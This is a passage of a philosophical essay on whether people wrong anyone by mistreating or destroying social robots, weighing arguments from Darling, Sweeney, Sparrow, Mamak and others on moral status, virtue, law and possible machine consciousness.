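Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asked whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, similar to laws against animal abuse. One of her arguments comes from Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that a man who shoots his dog when it can no longer work does the dog no wrong but damages his own humanity, because people who are cruel to animals become hard toward other people. Darling thinks cruelty to robots might have the same effect even if robots feel nothing, and the philosopher Anne Gerdes makes a similar argument.

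Sven Nyholm also denies that people have duties to robots that lack an inner life. According to one review of his book, *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots; Ethics, Agency and Anthropomorphism*, he thinks people should treat some robots with restraint out of respect for humans or other beings with moral status. Smashing a humanoid robot might show disrespect for humanity, and smashing an Aibo, a robot dog, might perhaps show disrespect for dogs. Nyholm writes only that Kant's principle "could" require some respect for robots, and another review, *Humans and Robots*, reasonably asks whether it does.

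Fictional dualism suggests a reply to Nyholm's claim that mistreating humanlike robots can disrespect humanity. On this view, the humanlike part of a robot is a fictional character, and Tolstoy did not disrespect humanity by having Anna Karenina throw herself under a train. But some fictions, such as racist caricatures, do insult real people, so Nyholm may be right about some ways of treating robots.

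On the relational view, a robot's own moral standing can depend on how people relate to it. Coeckelbergh defends one version in *Towards a social-relational approach*, where he proposes going by how robots appear to people. Gunkel, in *The Rights of Machines*, asks how people should respond to the healthcare robots that will increasingly care for them. Sweeney objects that people also respond to apparent suffering in fiction. Another difficulty is that manufacturers control how robots appear, so a company could gain protection for its robot by making it whimper, then remove that protection in the next update.

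Joanna Bryson thinks designers should avoid giving robots humanlike features that encourage people to become attached to them. According to The Daily Beast's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, she argues that "robots should be slaves", meaning that they exist to extend human abilities, and that rights would dangerously put them on an equal footing with people. Sweeney agrees that robots are tools, but replies that some work *because* people grow fond of them. This is a good reply about PARO, but it is less persuasive about the mine-clearing robot, since the colonel's sympathy for it stopped a test that might have saved soldiers' legs.

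### Distaste and the law

Sweeney thinks the law should leave people alone unless they harm others, so she asks whether destroying a robot harms anyone indirectly. She compares it with three categories of distasteful acts:

- **Category One** acts are distasteful but fully permitted, such as talking with one's mouth full or having extreme tattoos.
- **Category Two** acts are acceptable up to a point, such as swearing, shouting and kissing in public.
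- **Category Three** acts are always impermissible, such as public urination and indecency.

Sweeney thinks that when the law restricts distasteful behaviour, it is probably because someone can make a case that the behaviour causes significant indirect harm. She finds no such case against mistreating robots. Onlookers may feel a surge of empathy, but they know that the robot's "pain" is no more real than the pain in a play fight, so their distress should not last.

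She doesn't say which category robot destruction belongs to, but Category Two seems the best fit. Smashing an Aibo in a garage bothers nobody else, but if someone smashed one outside a nursery school, the police might reasonably step in to protect the children, though not the Aibo.

Sweeney's test also seems stricter than the law's. Few people suffer lasting distress from seeing a man urinate in the street, yet she accepts that the law may forbid it. So brief distress does not show that people should be free to destroy robots wherever they like. For a person with dementia who thinks PARO is alive, watching someone break it would be much like watching them kill an animal.

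Sweeney does not think everything legal is acceptable. She writes that teaching a child to destroy all of his teddies "in a series of sacrificial ceremonies" is legal but not good parenting.

### Whether cruelty spreads

Darling supports the Kantian argument by citing laws in many American states that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney replies that the link is only a correlation. A violent man may hurt both his dog and his children without either habit causing the other. Extending the argument to robots is harder still, because people believe that a yelping dog is in pain but not that a yelping robot is.

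David Levy, who has argued for robot rights, worries that children who see their parents scream at a robot will think it acceptable to scream at people. Sweeney replies that children also see their parents shout at laptops. The comparison is a little unfair, since a laptop doesn't appear to cry as a robot can. Better support for her view comes from a study that suggests children did not use conversational techniques they had learned with artificial agents when they talked to people.

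Sweeney's main comparison is with violent video games. Players of *Mortal Kombat* pull out their opponents' organs knowing that nobody is suffering. After several school shootings in the United States in the late 1990s, politicians and newspapers blamed such games. Sweeney thinks the evidence for this was hopelessly weak, partly because many of the killers had also been depressed and isolated at school. She adds that adolescents who play computer games, including the most violent ones, tend to have closer families, better mental health and a more positive view of school.

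But that is also a correlation, and adolescents from happy homes may simply be more likely to own a console. If correlations cannot show that games make people violent, they also cannot show that games are good for people. Sweeney's overview of these benefits also dates from 2002.

Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes two camps of researchers, each scornful of the other. One thinks it obvious that violent and sexist media influence behaviour. The other finds little or no evidence of this and stresses the lack of any visible effect on national crime rates. Sparrow adds that roboticists who want to use robots to educate people would find it awkward to deny that behaviour learned with robots carries over. They could reply that a child can learn fractions from a robot without learning cruelty from one, but they would need evidence that the two differ.

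Experiments are more informative than correlations. The psychologist Simone Kühn and colleagues randomly assigned adults to play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful game *The Sims 3* or no game for two months, and found no significant increase in aggression among those who played the violent one. This is evidence against the idea that adults quickly become aggressive from pretending to hurt people. It is much weaker evidence about a child who torments the same robot puppy for years. The child hits and kicks a robot that greets its owner at the door, whereas a player uses a controller to attack enemies that usually fight back.

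### Breaking a real object with one's own hands

No one is hurt when a film character dies, but a man who takes a hammer to an Aibo breaks a real robot. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, since film crews blow up real cars and hardly anyone thinks this makes the scene cruel. Destroying a working robot is wasteful in the same way as destroying a working television.

It seems more important that the man does the smashing himself, by choice, and could stop, whereas a cinema audience watches a death that a screenwriter chose. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* quotes the researcher Marieke Wieringa as saying that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot if it can simulate distress.

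Gamers also act rather than watch, but they do so by pressing buttons. The philosopher Marcus Schulzke argues that games therefore do not train people to kill, just as mastering *Guitar Hero* does not teach anyone to play the guitar. Sweeney concedes that this defence is weaker for robots, because kicking a robot is very like kicking a person.

One of Sweeney's two replies is that a robot has no soft flesh, sweat or warmth, so fighting it feels more like fighting a standard lamp. This is already out of date for some products, such as LilMilo, which has soft fur and a warm body. Sweeney also accepts that robots could eventually feel just like people to the touch.

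Her other reply is that hurting a living thing is *emotionally* different. She says that someone who enjoys destroying his robot is no more prepared to hurt a person than anyone else is. She offers no direct evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with her view that a damaged robot and an injured dog can prompt the same feeling. If they do, someone who keeps pulling the legs off a whimpering robot is getting practice at ignoring that feeling.

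But practice at ignoring a feeling doesn't necessarily make people cruel. Surgeons learn to ignore their discomfort at cutting people open, and actors who play murderers don't usually become dangerous. The effect may depend on why someone ignores the feeling, and on whether they are ignoring it or enjoying what prompts it.

### What cruelty to a robot might reveal

Sparrow thinks cruelty to a robot can show a bad character even if it has no effect on how someone treats people or animals. He relies on virtue ethics, which focuses on what sort of person to be and counts people's feelings and fantasies as part of their character. On this view, only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot.

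This may well be true of the man with the hammer, if he enjoys the thought of a dog in agony, but not of everyone who hits a robot. In a 2015 video, a man kicked Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Many commenters felt sorry for Spot or called the kick cruel, but the man was showing that the machine could keep its balance.

The make-believe account also offers a defence for people who play at cruelty. Someone who likes *Mortal Kombat* may enjoy winning, or find exploding organs absurd, without enjoying the idea of pain. Sparrow says it is unethical to enjoy representations of unethical behaviour, but this would mean that many people who read crime novels are acting unethically.

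The defence that someone is only playing does not always work. Sparrow imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is polite to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it viciously. The obvious explanation for this game is his attitude to real people.

Sparrow does not think that kindness to a robot shows good character. Virtue requires practical wisdom, and a wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from a pat. He argues that cruelty requires no such wisdom, just as a hopelessly incompetent attempt at murder is still attempted murder.

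But Sparrow's comparison with the incompetent murderer seems to fit only people who half-believe that the robot can suffer. The incompetent murderer thinks he might succeed. A man who is sure that his Aibo feels nothing is not trying to hurt it, just as a man who knowingly stabs a shop dummy is not attempting murder. Marta is not unwise to say goodnight to her Aibo either, since she never thought that it would benefit.

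Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether other people share Sparrow's intuition. They gave 146 American adults short stories about people who treated robots well or badly, and asked them to rate the characters' virtues and how permissible their actions were. Participants praised kindness about as much as they condemned cruelty. This result is not very secure, because answers to the three questions about permissibility were barely consistent with one another. Sparrow also makes a claim about what deserves praise, which a survey of what people praise cannot test. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, challenges that claim. According to Wang and colleagues, he argues that vice needs practical wisdom too, since someone who sets out to harm a robot has to know where it is vulnerable.

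Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, argue that robots deserve moral consideration but not rights. They think it makes no moral difference whether a person knows he is dealing with a robot, because habits form largely without reflection. They worry about violence, but also that an owner whose robot obeys every order and never objects may come to feel entitled to the same from people. They admit the evidence is sparse.

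If they are right, reminding oneself that the robot is a machine will not help much. They even warn that suppressing sympathy for robots could damage a person's capacity for empathy. This seems exaggerated if the reminder is only occasional, since people often tell themselves that a film is only a film and don't seem to become callous. But the worry that owners will get used to giving orders is harder for Sweeney to answer. An owner can be bossy without ever being violent, so studies of aggression in gamers would not detect this problem.

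Cappuccio and colleagues want few bans, and would rather influence designers and set good examples than punish owners. They would not criticise a worker whose job is to dismantle old robots.

### When someone destroys a beloved robot

The legal scholar Kamil Mamak imagines a woman, Inga, who has lived with a robot, Otto, for 40 years. She knows Otto has no inner life, but she loves him as a partner. A guest kicks Otto to pieces in front of her. Otto is an old model worth very little, and the authorities conclude that no crime has occurred. Mamak thinks the law should protect robots like Otto because of what they mean to the people who love them.

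Sweeney disagrees with Mamak's proposal. Suppose Inga had spent her life writing a novel, and an acquaintance burned the only manuscript to hurt her. This would be terrible, but Sweeney doesn't think Inga's love for the manuscript should give it a special legal status. She also objects that the proposal would create a two-tier society, in which people could mistreat robots that nobody loved.

If robots have no minds, an unloved robot can't be treated unfairly, so Sweeney's worry about it is odd. The manuscript comparison is a better argument, but even it doesn't show that a court should ignore Inga's feelings. Whether Tristan had destroyed a novel or a robot, a judge could give him a heavier sentence because he knew how much it would hurt her.

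Sweeney suggests that destroying a beloved robot could sometimes be a hate crime. Suppose that Tristan destroys Otto, the robot Inga loves, because he despises people who love robots. If such people became a recognised minority in need of protection, the law could treat this as a prejudiced attack on Inga without giving Otto any rights.

The proposal fits fictional dualism well because the victim is a person, but it covers few cases. A guest who kicks Otto to pieces because he is drunk causes Inga the same loss as a prejudiced attacker would, but he has no prejudice against her. *Rage against robots* (2023) also recommends using the language of hate crime for some attacks on robots, and compares the attackers with the machine wreckers of past centuries. Sweeney's reasoning would not extend to someone who smashes a warehouse robot because he fears for his job, since he need not hate people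 who love robots.

She is more convincing about grief. If Otto breaks down and Inga's friends offer to buy her a newer model, they make her loss worse by refusing to recognise it. Psychologists call this disenfranchised grief, and people whose pets have died often experience it. Her friends can take her grief seriously without believing that Otto had feelings.

### If the machine might have a mind

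Sweeney's case for letting people destroy robots assumes that robots feel nothing. She grants that technology may change this, and wrote in 2022 that the case for robot rights would need reassessing if people came to believe that robots might feel pain. It would be safer to reassess it once there is reasonable evidence that robots feel pain, because people could be slow to believe it.

The assumption is very safe for PARO and the Roomba but more controversial for robots that run on language models. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue that machines are not the kind of thing that anyone can grant or deny rights, and that society should be discussing limits on machines instead. The same year, the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and several colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems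 will soon be conscious, and that companies should start preparing for it. Keeling and Street's argument about chatbot characters adds to the uncertainty, although it concerns beliefs and desires rather than feelings.

Monash Lens concludes that we need not worry about robots' suffering for the foreseeable future, because we don't know what makes humans conscious and have no idea how to produce sentience in a robot. Although this ignorance makes it unlikely that anyone will build a sentient robot on purpose, it also makes it harder to know whether someone has built one by accident.

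If we don't know whether a robot has mental states, an owner's pity for the character she imagines is still no evidence that her robot puppy suffers. But the puppy is then more like a gerbil than a Roomba, and it no longer follows that she may treat it however she likes.

How much the possibility of hurting a robot matters depends partly on what people would have to give up to be careful. If there is a 1% chance that hitting a robot puppy hurts it, its owner should not hit it for fun, because she would give up almost nothing by stopping. The same 1% chance would not justify rescuing the puppy from a fire before a person.

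It is harder to know what being careful involves. Suppose a simple program makes a robot puppy whimper when someone drops it, while a language model in a data centre writes what the puppy says. If the language model has feelings, the whimper isn't evidence of them, and stroking the puppy may not make the model feel any better. Jonathan Birch thinks we should take seriously both the possibility that millions of people will mistake an AI's role-play for a humanlike mind and the possibility that AI could have a kind of consciousness very unlike ours. An owner could wrongly attribute a humanlike mind to a robot and also overlook an unfamiliar kind of consciousness that it does have.

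Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed in 2015 that designers should build AI systems that prompt reactions suited to their real moral status, and avoid building systems whose status is unclear. PARO can meet the first condition if its users are making believe, because they can be fond of it without thinking they owe it anything. A talking robot puppy may not meet the second. Bryson's advice to make robots look like tools would prevent some misplaced sympathy, but if the software did have feelings, putting it in a plain metal box would only make those feelings easier to ignore.

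Make-believe could also make robots easier to ignore. Søren Kierkegaard tells of a clown who comes on stage to warn the audience that the theatre is on fire. They think it is part of the act and applaud, and when he repeats the warning they applaud harder. Similarly, someone who has spent years treating a robot's "I'm frightened" as a line in a story may not notice if the robot ever says it because it is frightened.

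There seems to be no direct evidence that this happens, and the habit could instead make people quicker to sympathise with machines. But people have used convenient explanations to dismiss real suffering before, and "it's only a character" could become another. Until the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many believed that babies' reactions to pain were only reflexes.
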